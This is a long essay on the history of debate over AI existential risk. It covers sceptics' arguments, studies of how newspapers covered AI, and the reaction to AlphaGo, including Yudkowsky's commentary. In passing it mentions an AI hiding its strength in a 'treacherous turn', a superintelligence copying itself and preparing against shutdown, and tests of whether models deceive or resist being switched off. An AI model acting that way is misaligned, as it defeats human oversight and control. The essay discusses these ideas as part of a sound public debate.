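Cegłowski spent half of his talk on the people who feared superintelligence rather than on machines. He asked his audience to imagine strangers in robes coming to the door with a persuasive argument that a UFO was on its way. Listeners could judge the argument on its merits, which he called the inside view, or consider the kind of people making it, which he called the outside view. From outside, he thought, the fear of superintelligence looked like a religion for people who had given up religion, with an all-powerful being, a coming day of judgement, four different routes to immortality, and an urgent need for money. Lanier had made the same comparison on Edge two years earlier. Shermer made a related argument, writing that apocalyptic predictions had a "zero percent historical success rate".

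Cegłowski had learned that he was easy to persuade. When he drove home through Vermont at night, he used to listen to a radio show about conspiracies and pull over, convinced that aliens were about to abduct him. An essay by Scott Alexander gave him the idea that people who are easily persuaded should distrust persuasive arguments. He called his own summary of Bostrom a caricature, meant to "vaccinate" people against Bostrom's idea.

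Gray replied that many people before the Wright brothers had wrongly believed they could fly, but betting against the brothers for that reason would have lost you money. Gray added that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that you have to look at the arguments and the results to tell them apart. This seems right. The outside view is a sensible reason to start out doubtful, and to stay doubtful if you have no time to look further, but it works equally well against a strange idea that is true. Shermer's statistic is even weaker evidence about extinction. Anyone able to count the failed predictions belongs to a species that has survived, so the predictions' success rate would be zero whether the danger was large or small.

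One of the outside arguments identified a real weakness. Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment. Gray conceded that the difficulty of testing predictions was "a huge problem", and said MIRI tried to limit it by stating its ideas precisely enough for others to find the mistakes. In 2016 neither man could point to an AI system capable enough to study. Researchers can now test whether a model deceives them or resists being shut down, so the complaint had lost much of its force by June 2026, when Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) quoted it.

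### The harms already here

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, objected to the attention the warnings received but did not dispute the five steps. In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (New York Times, June 2016), she wrote that the warnings from Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and "spawned a multitude of conferences", while sexism and racism were finding their way into the algorithms that already sorted people at work and in the courts. She argued that the loudest voices were affluent white men, for whom an "artificially intelligent apex predator" might well be the biggest threat, but that for people who already faced discrimination, "the threats are here".

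In October *Nature* published *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016), which made the same charge against scientists. It argued that fear of the future was distracting them from the risks of systems already in use. Cegłowski agreed. He had opened his talk with the physicists of 1945, who checked whether an atomic test could set the nitrogen in the air on fire, and he ended by imagining that they had thought only about that danger and forgotten they were building a bomb.

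The distraction argument could be correct even if every step of Bostrom's argument were sound, because it is about how people spend their time and money. It therefore needs evidence about how they spend them, and in 2016 neither side had much. Gray guessed that attention to one danger would "probably" help people notice others. It also isn't obvious that MIRI's mathematicians would have been auditing sentencing software if they had never heard of superintelligence. Crawford's case is stronger for front pages and ministers' schedules, where attention is scarce.

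Better evidence came later, when the Zurich experiments on people who had read apocalyptic warnings counted against the distraction argument. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, add that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction grew, and that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in the same month that he vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They concluded that the distraction claim lacked support, though they allowed that there could be some trade-offs. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which sponsored several of the warnings. This evidence is all from the 2020s, when every kind of AI story got plenty of attention, and nobody seems to have measured whether the warnings were a distraction in 2016.

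### Counting the robots

Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, so he knew better than most critics how long it takes to build a useful machine. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), he advised readers to "relax. Chill." He thought it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI at any time in the next few hundred years. He wrote that the Roomba was perhaps the most independent robot in the world, yet it did not know that people or houses exist.

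Brooks argued that building intelligence, like landing an aeroplane on a branch, would take more than computing power. Birds land on branches all the time, but people had flown aeroplanes for over a century before anyone got one to do it. More computing power had helped, but the advance came from working out the mathematics of stalling wings. Deep learning, he said, could label a picture as a cat but could not teach a machine that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. He thought that with spectacular luck, we might have AI with the intentions of a lizard within 30 years.

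Brooks returned to the theme in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), which opens by complaining of "hysteria". Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) reproduces a passage in which he responds to a forecast that robots would soon replace over 90% of workers in certain physical jobs. He points out that no robots were doing those jobs and that none had given a realistic demonstration. He also lists AI "that has values different from ours" among the things people fear that he says will not happen.

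Counting existing machines is a good way to judge how quickly a technology will spread, because factories, repairs and customers all take time. Brooks's forecasts about robots have held up well. In November 2026 Robohub reported that a new study still described AI with a body as a grand challenge. But counting is a poor guide to what researchers are about to discover, and there his forecast failed. In less than ten years, the deep learning he doubted, with far more data and computing power, led to language models that can explain at length why a cat is more like a dog than a salamander.

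Brooks also cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, which found that experts did no better than anyone else and that people in every decade tended to put it 15 to 25 years away. He concluded that "no one knows", so his own estimate of "centuries" was also a guess.

Brooks's objection matters for how urgent the problem was but hardly affects the five steps. He was objecting to the "intentionally evil" machine of the popular version. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) praised him for dispelling myths about current AI but argued that the dispute had come down to whether people were for or against "AI", with those who associated the word with films seeing mad scientists and those who associated it with their day jobs seeing technophobes.

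### The arguments that lasted

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, picked out the three objections they considered most popular in the media after ChatGPT's release. The first is Crawford's distraction argument. The second, which they call the argument from human frailty, is that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as greed and carelessness, so society should work on those failings. The third, which comes directly from Schmidt and Pinker, is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous machine. Swoboda and colleagues quote *Enlightenment Now* (2018), in which Pinker imagined a malevolent, tamperproof doomsday computer and told readers "don't build one."

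The list from Swoboda and colleagues leaves out Kelly's argument about the dimensions of intelligence, Pinker's about alpha males and Cegłowski's comparison with religion. They chose the arguments by judgement and did not count articles, so these omissions are only weak evidence that the three had faded. The argument that a superintelligent machine would be wise was still being made in 2024, when Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* that she did not believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values".

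They find all three arguments inadequate. The argument from human frailty becomes trivial if every possible disaster counts as somebody's failing, and people who want to correct the failings that matter may have to study takeover scenarios to identify them. On the chances to intervene, they distinguish between the time before anybody builds a superintelligence and the time after. They think it would be too late afterwards, since such a machine could copy itself elsewhere and prepare for attempts to switch it off. This will not persuade a critic like Kelly or Brooks, who doubts that any machine would have those powers.

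Their reply about the period before a superintelligence is built is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on what one could do. Pinker's advice not to build a dangerous system works only if people can recognise one in advance and everyone agrees to stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause their largest projects for six months, and none did. Schmidt himself said that year that AI posed an existential risk, though he was thinking mainly of people misusing it. Pinker had offered his advice as a reason not to worry, but in 2025 Hinton and Bengio asked governments to enforce it by prohibiting the development of superintelligence.

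## What did newspapers do with the argument?

People on both sides of the dispute thought the press had been alarmist. Bengio complained of fear-mongering, the Future of Life Institute complained of journalists fixated on robots, and Etzioni and his opponents agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom, though they agreed on little else. The headlines about Facebook's chatbots fit that view, but anyone can find a dozen silly headlines on any subject, so these don't show what newspapers usually printed.

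Media researchers have studied this with content analysis, in which people or software sort a sample of texts into fixed categories and count the results. Their findings mostly contradict the complaint. Between 2014 and 2018, the newspapers they studied covered AI chiefly as a business story, and the coverage was somewhat more hopeful than gloomy. Warnings of catastrophe became more common but remained a small part of the coverage and seldom came with much explanation.

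### Thirty years of The New York Times

The longest count is in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz, who had convened the 2009 panel at Asilomar. They collected every article The New York Times published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than 3 million, and extracted the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot".

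Three workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, read each paragraph for 15 cents each. They rated how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic it was, and ticked any of fifteen hopes and concerns they found in it. One concern was loss of control, which Fast and Horvitz illustrated with Skynet and the film *Ex Machina*.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years that Fast and Horvitz studied. Coverage of AI was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009, as articles of both kinds increased. The rise began almost five years before *Superintelligence*, so Bostrom and Musk can't have started it. Fast and Horvitz did not know the cause, but they noted that the rise followed advances in neural networks and the front-page story about Horvitz's panel.

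By the end of the period, the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control had grown to more than triple its level in the 1980s. But the workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years, which is less than 3% of the paragraphs they read if each mention is one paragraph.

Even 231 is probably too high, because Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if just one of the three workers ticked it. They tested this rule on military uses of AI by checking the paragraphs themselves, and found that 81% of the labels were correct. Requiring two votes made every label correct but missed 41% of the genuine cases, so they chose the looser rule. If that rule worked equally well for loss of control, about 187 of the 231 mentions were genuine, or six a year. It may have worked less well, since a killer drone is easier to recognise than a loss of control.

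The label also covers both paragraphs that pass on a warning and paragraphs that describe scientists who doubt it, whether the machine resembles Skynet or the paperclip maximiser. Fast and Horvitz's 2009 example comes from the front-page story about Horvitz's mostly sceptical panel. But they had a separate label for a singularity that harms humanity, so some paragraphs about Bostrom's argument may be missing from the 231.

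The optimism figures are rough too. Workers agreed about 70% of the time on whether a text was optimistic or pessimistic, and an article counted as optimistic if its average rating was even slightly above the midpoint. A ratio of two or three to one is probably large enough to hold despite this imprecision.

Fast and Horvitz also looked at the subject tags that The New York Times attaches to its articles, to find which ones appeared unusually often on articles about AI. Their sample of these tags for 2010 to 2015 includes "driverless vehicles", "start-ups", "cloud computing" and "doomsday". "Doomsday" seems to reflect the warnings from Hawking and Musk, but a tag could qualify with only two articles about AI.

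To see whether the trend went beyond one newspaper, the researchers trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". In a sample of 100 posts, it was right about 80% of the time. Talk of losing control of AI rose on Reddit much as it had in the newspaper. This is some evidence of a wider change in opinion, but a program trained on newspaper paragraphs will be best at finding fears expressed in newspaper language. Reddit users also often discuss newspaper stories, so the two sources are not fully independent.

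### Mostly business

For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) searched The New York Times, The Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times, USA Today and the New York Post for articles from January 2009 to September 2018 that mentioned artificial intelligence. They report 2,485 articles, but their totals for the five papers add up to 2,211. The difference of 274 equals their total for the Los Angeles Times, so they probably added that total twice.

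Three graduate students then coded a random sample of 399 of the articles, drawn in proportion to the number from each year and each newspaper. They recorded each article's main topic and whether it mentioned risks, benefits, both or neither.

| Main topic | Articles | Risks only | Benefits only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and economy | 143 | 15 | 51 | 31 | 46 |
| Science and technology | 96 | 23 | 24 | 29 | 20 |
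| Politics and policy | 49 | 16 | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| Threats | 34 | 13 | 0 | 17 | 4 |
| Ethics | 25 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Science fiction | 15 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Entertainment, education and other | 37 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 18 |
| All | 399 | 89 | 96 | 99 | 115 |

Threats were the main topic of 34 articles, or 8.5%, and half of those also mentioned benefits. The coders found neither a risk nor a benefit in four articles that were mainly about threats, which suggests that the coding was a little rough. Business was the main topic four times as often. Business articles were more than three times as likely to mention only benefits as only risks.

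Over the whole sample, though, articles that mentioned only benefits barely outnumbered those that mentioned only risks. The balance was much more even than the two or three to one that Fast and Horvitz found. The two studies measured different things, but part of the difference may reflect a real change in coverage. More than four-fifths of the 399 articles date from 2016 or later, and Chuan and colleagues found that negative articles became more common as coverage grew, especially in 2018.

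The lopsided dates also mean that the study is weakest for the years when the warnings were new. The yearly percentages imply that only ten of the coded articles come from 2014, the year of Bostrom's book, Musk's remark about "summoning the demon" and Hawking's BBC interview. Business was the main topic of six of them, but ten articles are too few to rely on much. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) also found very few articles before 2016 with AI as a main subject in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. With so little else in the papers about AI, a handful of stories about Hawking and Musk could have made up a large share of what a reader saw on the subject in 2014.

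The coders also scored how specifically each article discussed a risk or benefit, on a three-point scale. Articles were more specific about misuse, ethical problems, lost jobs, privacy and technical shortcomings than about any benefit. They were vague about threats to human existence and AI running out of control. This fits popular versions of the argument generally, which kept the conclusion but left out the steps leading to it.

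Journalists were only partly to blame for the vagueness. A reporter could name a company that had leaked its customers' data or a factory that had replaced its workers, but AI had not caused an extinction, so the reporter would have had to explain how it could. That explanation took Urban two very long posts, and few editors would have given a reporter that much space.

Ethics was a topic, though not necessarily the main one, in 8.1% of the articles from 2017 and 26.8% of those from 2018, a rise from about ten articles to 38. Articles that discussed threats also reached a new high in 2018. The increase in both is weak evidence against Kate Crawford's charge that the warnings were a distraction, since a distraction might be expected to push out stories about ethics. It is weak because nobody can say how many articles about bias and privacy the papers would have printed without Musk's warnings.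 Chuan and colleagues complained that most of the articles on ethics raised a general question about it in the headline, the introduction or the last paragraph and did not discuss it further.

### Who did the talking

Reporters relied mainly on companies, and the coverage would have been much darker if they had relied mainly on people who feared AI. Chuan and colleagues found that 64.7% of the articles they studied cited somebody from a business, while 29.1% cited a scientist and 23.6% an expert in some other field.

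J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Nielsen examined eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets for a 2018 study. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* summarises their results. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, including running shoes, sex robots and a scheme to preserve brains. A third relied on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice the share that relied on academics and six times the share that relied on government.

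Brennen's complaint was almost the opposite of Bengio's. He thought the press was amplifying companies' claims about their own products and presenting AI as the answer to problems from cancer to coffee delivery without asking whether it was the best answer. He also thought this made AI look like a private commercial matter and left little room for governments to act. A reader who shared Bostrom's worries could have made the same complaint, since the open letters and Musk's call for regulation both rested on the idea that AI was a public concern.

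Of the British articles, 12% mentioned Elon Musk, which complicates the contrast between business news and alarm. Musk was a business figure but also the best-known person warning about AI, and a study that sorts sources by employer groups him with executives selling products. The Reuters Institute does not say how many of these articles quoted his warnings and how many were about self-driving cars. Even so, a reader of the British business pages in 2018 must have come across his opinion of AI fairly often, in articles that were otherwise about products.

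The best evidence on how an article's sources relate to its tone comes from a later period. Vicsek and colleagues coded 208 articles published in their three newspapers between July 2021 and June 2022, and noted whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion. They counted university researchers who were building the product as having a stake. Of the 52 articles in which everyone cited had a stake, 71% focused mainly on benefits. Of the 41 that cited nobody with a stake, including those that cited nobody at all, 12% did.

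This doesn't prove that the sources set the tone, because the choice of story may explain both. A reporter covering a new product calls the company that made it, while a reporter investigating a harm calls someone else. The newspaper also made a difference. Among articles that cited only people with a stake, 38% in The New York Times still focused mainly on costs, because the journalists added their own criticisms, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal.

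Superintelligence had almost vanished from these papers by 2021. Vicsek and colleagues found the word in hardly any of the 208 articles, and the writers who used it usually criticised the idea as unrealistic. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity, and only five mentioned the fear of massive job losses. The most common complaint, made in over half the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. The elite papers were at their most sceptical about AI's abilities shortly before ChatGPT made those abilities front-page news. The sample ends five months before ChatGPT's release.

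### Why it looked alarmist

Lucy Obozintsev's master's thesis at the University of Delaware, *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), found by counting that headlines such as CNN's "Robots: Our New Overlords" were not typical. The thesis opens with such headlines and remarks, in line with the usual impression of the press, that apprehension seems to be a common theme.

Obozintsev's sample was small: 64 articles and broadcast segments from The New York Times, The Washington Post, USA Today and CNN, published or aired between 2007 and 2017, all with "artificial intelligence" in the headline or opening. Obozintsev looked for eight frames, or ways of presenting what an issue is about, and an item could have several. The most common was social progress, which appeared in 43 items, or 67% (the thesis mistakenly prints 57%). "Pandora's box", or runaway science, appeared in 21, about a third. Twenty treated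 AI as a race between companies or countries.

Obozintsev's figure of a third is far higher than the 8.5% of articles that Chuan and colleagues classed as mainly about threats. Most of the gap probably comes from the method. Chuan and colleagues searched for the phrase anywhere in an article, which brings in many that mention AI only in passing, and they counted only the main topic. Obozintsev counted a frame wherever it appeared. The runaway-science frame is also broad. Obozintsev's two examples are alarming, but neither is Bostrom's argument: a story in which Musk calls AI the most likely cause of a third world war, and one about automated weapons that people might find hard to control.

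A second person coded a fifth of the items, and Obozintsev acknowledged that the two coders may have agreed on the frightening frame more by chance than by judgement. One third is therefore a rough estimate of the share of American news stories about AI that contained something frightening. That frame was still only half as common as the hopeful one.

Nine of the 64 items referred to a fictional AI, usually the Terminator or HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Five of the nine also had the runaway-science frame. These references were rare but easy to remember, which may be one reason people who disliked the coverage thought there was so much of it.

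More importantly, these studies all give every article the same weight. A paragraph about a start-up's funding counts as much as Hawking telling the BBC that AI could end the human race, although people all over the world read and shared the Hawking story. The counts are good evidence of what newspapers printed but not of what their readers noticed. Readers choose what to click on, so they could have seen a much more frightening selection of stories than the papers offered.

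The studies also offer little evidence about the outlets most likely to be alarmist. The New York Post, the only tabloid among the American papers, supplied 14 articles in nearly ten years, or about two or three in the coded sample. The New York Times supplied two-thirds of the total. The American studies did not include anything like The Sun or the websites that spread the Facebook story. It is fair to conclude that the leading American papers were not alarmist and that British coverage in 2018 was mainly about industry. It is still unclear whether the popular press and click-driven websites were alarmist, though the examples people complained about suggest that many were.

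### What one article did to its readers

In March 2018, Obozintsev also ran an experiment to see whether an article's framing changes what readers think of AI. Obozintsev took a New York Times article about software that recognises people's emotions and edited it into four versions. One had only a neutral introduction, and the others added benefits (such as better medical treatment), dangers, or both. Each of 176 students read one randomly assigned version and then answered questions about AI for extra credit.

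The versions made almost no difference. Students who had read about the dangers were no more worried or afraid than the others, did not think AI less safe, and were no more likely to agree that machines might become smart enough to control humans. The one significant result was that students who read about both benefits and dangers were more hopeful and enthusiastic. Obozintsev suggested that admitting the dangers had made the benefits more believable. But this was one of more than thirty statistical tests, and at the usual threshold one or two would be significant by chance.

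The experiment is a weak test of the warnings in any case. The "dangers" version was about privacy: insurers might raise the fees of customers who seemed depressed, and employers might give more work to staff who looked bored. It did not mention extinction. Obozintsev also did not check that the students had read the article. Alexander's readers, who did become more worried, had spent much longer reading essays that argued directly that the danger was real.

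When Obozintsev asked the students what came to mind when they heard or read about AI, most described a threat to humanity, whichever version they had been given. One wrote of AI "becoming too advanced for us humans to control". Others wrote "Robot apocalypse" or "Skynet / The Terminator movies". They had just rated how worried and afraid they felt, which may have pushed their thoughts in that direction, but an article about insurance fees would not have given them the idea of a robot apocalypse. They already had it, and they probably didn't get it from the newspapers in these studies, which mostly printed business news.

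## What changed after AlphaGo?

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional and one of the world's strongest players, at the board game Go. They played five games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, AlphaGo won all but the fourth, and every game ended in a resignation. DeepMind said it would give the million-dollar prize to charities.

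Computers took much longer to master Go than chess. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves at a typical turn, against about 35 in chess, so a program can't look far ahead by checking them all. It is also hard to tell who is winning until late in the game. DeepMind trained one neural network to pick out promising moves, first by imitating a large collection of human games and then by playing against versions of itself. A second network estimated the chance of winning from any position. AlphaGo searched ahead mainly along the moves the first network favoured and used the second to judge the resulting positions. It had already beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, but DeepMind kept the result quiet until late January 2016.

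### How surprising was it?

After Deep Blue won at chess in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. In 2014, Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that the best Go programs had reached the level of a very strong amateur and were gaining about one dan, or rank, a year. At that rate, he wrote, they might beat the world champion "in about a decade".

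*Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) collected reactions to the Fan Hui result. Francesca Rossi, an AI scientist at IBM, said that researchers had been waiting for computers to master Go but "did not expect this to happen so soon". Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute said that many experts had not expected it within the next decade. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Demis Hassabis (2026) likewise described the win as coming "a decade before many experts thought possible".

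The trend made AlphaGo's win less surprising than these remarks suggest. Professional ranks lie much closer together than amateur ones, so counting ranks overstates how far a program gaining one amateur rank a year has to go. A commenter on *June 2012*, a LessWrong post about old forecasts, later calculated that the 2012 trend would have Zen, the program Bostrom had in mind, winning in about five years. AlphaGo won in about four. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) puts the time from human beginner to superhuman play at more than 30 years, so the experts were wrong about the last few years of a long and fairly steady climb.

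Go players were more shocked. When AlphaGo led 2–0, Lynn reported in a memo for the University of British Columbia that Lee Sedol and other top professionals had expected an overwhelming victory for humans. After the second defeat, Lee Sedol called himself "nearly speechless". Conn (2016) writes in *The Human Dethroning Continues* that AlphaGo made moves in that game that many commentators thought were errors but that later gave it the advantage.

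### A game that looked even

Yudkowsky had already taken the January announcement as a sign that little time might remain, though he had not seen Deep Blue or driverless cars that way. While AlphaGo was winning the third game, he posted a long commentary on Facebook, which the Future of Life Institute republished as *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (Yudkowsky, 2016). He began by asking why professionals had thought the first two games favoured Lee Sedol until late on, and suspected that they had misread the board.

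He offered AlphaGo's goal as the explanation. AlphaGo tries to maximize its probability of winning, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. It would therefore choose a move with a 95% chance of winning by half a point over one with a 90% chance of winning by twenty. A human watching the score would see a close game, even as the human opponent's chances shrank with every slightly imperfect reply. Spectators in Seoul saw something like this. A LessWrong thread, *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, quoted a guest who had watched Hassabis pass his phone round to smiling Google executives about three hours into one game. The expert commentators could not yet tell who was ahead, and Lee Sedol resigned half an hour later.

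Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo's play illustrated, on a small scale, several claims about superintelligence. People had assumed that a strong player would build up a visible lead, as human players who are trying to win do. But DeepMind had given AlphaGo the goal of winning, and early territory turned out to matter less than people thought. People who give a machine a goal can be just as wrong about how it will pursue that goal. He also used AlphaGo to explain how to think about a paperclip maximiser, suggesting that people picture a time machine whose output always happens to lead to the most paperclips, rather than imagine the maximiser's psychology. Real machines will do worse than that, but a person can't predict where without being at least as good at the task.

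The closeness of the games reminded him of Bostrom's treacherous turn, since someone facing a smarter opponent may not know anything is wrong until the end. He said this was only a resemblance. AlphaGo probably did not model its opponent as human and played as though it faced another AlphaGo, so it was not hiding its strength from anyone.

Then AlphaGo made some plainly bad moves in the fourth game, and Lee Sedol won. Yudkowsky added notes to his post saying that the game partly invalidated it and suggesting that AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs", mixing moves too clever for people to follow with moves that were "actually stupid". He admitted that MIRI had not thought much about that possibility. The correction weakens his original claim that people who think they have spotted a mistake by AlphaGo should assume they are wrong. DeepMind's later versions were far stronger, but the bugs may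 be a lasting feature of such systems. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games, using a trick that another program had found.

Yudkowsky also brought the match into his old argument with Hanson, who had doubted that one project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. He argued that DeepMind had passed every other Go program with one big idea, without buying components from rivals, even though it published its methods. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol five months after beating Fan Hui. Andrew Ng had compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Yudkowsky joked on Twitter that it had taken only five months to go from landing one person on Mars to Mars being overpopulated. His point about speed was fair, but DeepMind's lead did not last. By 2017 the Chinese company Tencent had a program that could beat top professionals, which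 is closer to what Hanson would have predicted.

### Only a game

Bostrom reacted to AlphaGo's victory more calmly than Yudkowsky. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Google's Go Victory Is Just a Glimpse* (2016) reproduced Bostrom's comment that the technology was "very much continuous with what has been under development for the last several years".

Sceptics pointed out that Go suits computers about as well as any hard problem can. The rules never change, both players see everything, and a program can play millions of practice games in which mistakes do no harm. Nobody can practise running a company or treating a new disease that way. Yann LeCun gave the most useful version of this objection on Facebook during the match. If intelligence were a cake, he wrote, learning by reward would be only the cherry. The cake itself would be learning from raw experience with nobody to supply the answers, which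 researchers did not yet know how to do. He was right about where the next advance would come from. The language models that followed learned mostly by predicting raw text, with reward training added afterwards. But he had given the lack of such a method as a reason to think "true AI" was still far away, and researchers worked out a good deal of it within a few years.

Another reason for caution was that performance in games has a ceiling. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) looked at chess, where the best programs' ratings had grown by about 50 points a year. Perfect play, which the post calls the "Rating of God", would be rated about 3600. The best program on the post's graph was around 3400, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, might be around 3500. Under the rating formula, a player 100 points behind scores on average 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(100/400)), so AlphaZero would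 already take about 36% of the points from a perfect opponent. At 50 points a year, growth could continue for only a couple more years.

This is a good answer to anyone who assumes a rising trend will continue forever, but the ceiling can still be far above human level. The highest rating any human has reached is about 2880. If the human and computer scales are comparable, that player would score under 2% against perfect play. Nobody knows how much room there is above human level in science, hacking or persuasion, but step 5 of Bostrom's argument requires only enough for an AI to beat people.

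### No fire alarm

In October 2017 Yudkowsky returned to AlphaGo in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay that people who worry about AI still cite. It begins with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Five of the eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

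Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. Yet people who ignore smoke will leave when the alarm rings. Yudkowsky concluded that an alarm mainly lets people react without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He thought there would never be such an alarm for AI, so people who planned to start working on safety once human-level AI was clearly near would never start.

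He gave several reasons. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he produced one in 1942. He argued that if the people doing the work could not see it coming, outsiders could not either, because the date depends on what the best-informed project knows, and outsiders don't know it. Researchers also judge how far off an advance is by how hard their work feels, but work at the frontier always feels hard because it deals with problems that are still difficult. Meanwhile, the field was moving quickly. By his informal count on Twitter, one computer science graduate could do in a week anything that the whole field could do with neural networks five years before.

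In the essay, Yudkowsky describes a conference panel of eminent AI researchers who agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one suggested a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and another suggested a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret. A few months later, a paper reported a record score of about 70% on the schemas. The Winograd prediction seems to have held, so the panellists had some ability to forecast two years ahead, but programs passed 80% in 2019, only a little after the two years were up.

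Yudkowsky also cited Katja Grace's survey, in which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* within 44 years. Other researchers in the same survey, asked about every *occupation*, said 121 years. He took the gap as a sign that the researchers had no model behind their numbers. A commenter suggested a less damning explanation. Those asked about occupations had first answered questions about particular jobs, ending with one they expected to be automated especially late, and may have felt bound to put "all occupations" later still. The researchers would then have been consistent, but the order of the questions would still have shifted their answer by decades.

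Whether AlphaGo was an early warning sign of advanced AI was open to dispute. Yudkowsky thought that Deep Blue had mostly taught people that chess was easier than it looked. AlphaGo seemed different to him because DeepMind had applied fairly general methods to Go, which suggested that those methods would go further than he had expected. But he admitted that if someone replied that Go had turned out to be easy too, he did not know how to prove them wrong. He also wrote that people had once given Go as an example of what you see "before the end". When one LessWrong reader asked who had ever said so, another replied that Go had been on his own list and that seeing a computer master it had made him far more worried. One such reply hardly shows that the view was common.

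On the discussion site MetaFilter, in a thread also titled *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a reader objected that AI had the opposite problem, having been ten years away for longer than he had been alive. This is the essay's weak point, because Wright and Fermi are cases where cautious forecasts were wrong, and Yudkowsky did not set them against the AI researchers of the 1960s, who expected success within a generation. He did grant that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right. His examples support great uncertainty about dates, which is a good reason to begin early, and that is all he was asking for. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) highlighted the same practical conclusion, that people can act without an alarm or fail to act until it is too late.

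In his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence," Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, "So there isn't going to be a fire alarm. Period." This now looks too strong, because after the 2023 statement on extinction risk, a scientist could raise the subject without embarrassment. He also expected researchers to keep disagreeing about how near the danger was, however impressive the systems became, and they have.

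### The shock in Seoul

The match had its largest audience in East Asia, where Go is a serious profession. South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* cited a South Korean headline about the "Horrifying Evolution" of AI and a Go correspondent's remark after one defeat that many people had gone drinking. Korean writers called the match the "AlphaGo shock". A conference paper, *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, describes it as the first time all of Korean society had witnessed the power of AI.

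In South Korea, discussion of AlphaGo turned almost at once to industry. Korea JoongAng Daily's *The AlphaGo shock*, an editorial published the day after the last game, blamed the country's lag in AI on its focus on hardware such as memory chips, and called for more research money and better education. On 17 March President Park Geun-hye said that Korea was "ironically lucky" to have learned the importance of AI "before it is too late". The passages of a *Nature* report in Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research* show that "too late" meant falling behind in a growth industry, which newspapers were worrying about. Korea Exposé's *A Year After AlphaGo, Fourth Industrial Revolution* also describes a plan to train 6,500 experts. World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* covers the darker topics in the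 debate, which were jobs, inequality and whom a driverless car should save in an accident.

The best evidence on what Koreans read about AI is Soo-Sang Lee's *Analysis of Subject Category on Artificial Intelligence Discourse in Newspaper Articles* (2017). Lee sorted 1,210 passages by subject from 525 articles published between January 2016 and June 2017 in the conservative *Chosun Ilbo* and the progressive *Hankyoreh*.

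| Subject | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI (medicine, assistants, cars and so on) | 305 | 25% |
| AlphaGo | 200 | 17% |
| Issues and opinions | 188 | 16% |
| Companies | 180 | 15% |
| The "age of AI", including policy and education | 169 | 14% |
| Research | 87 | 7% |
| Other | 81 | 7% |

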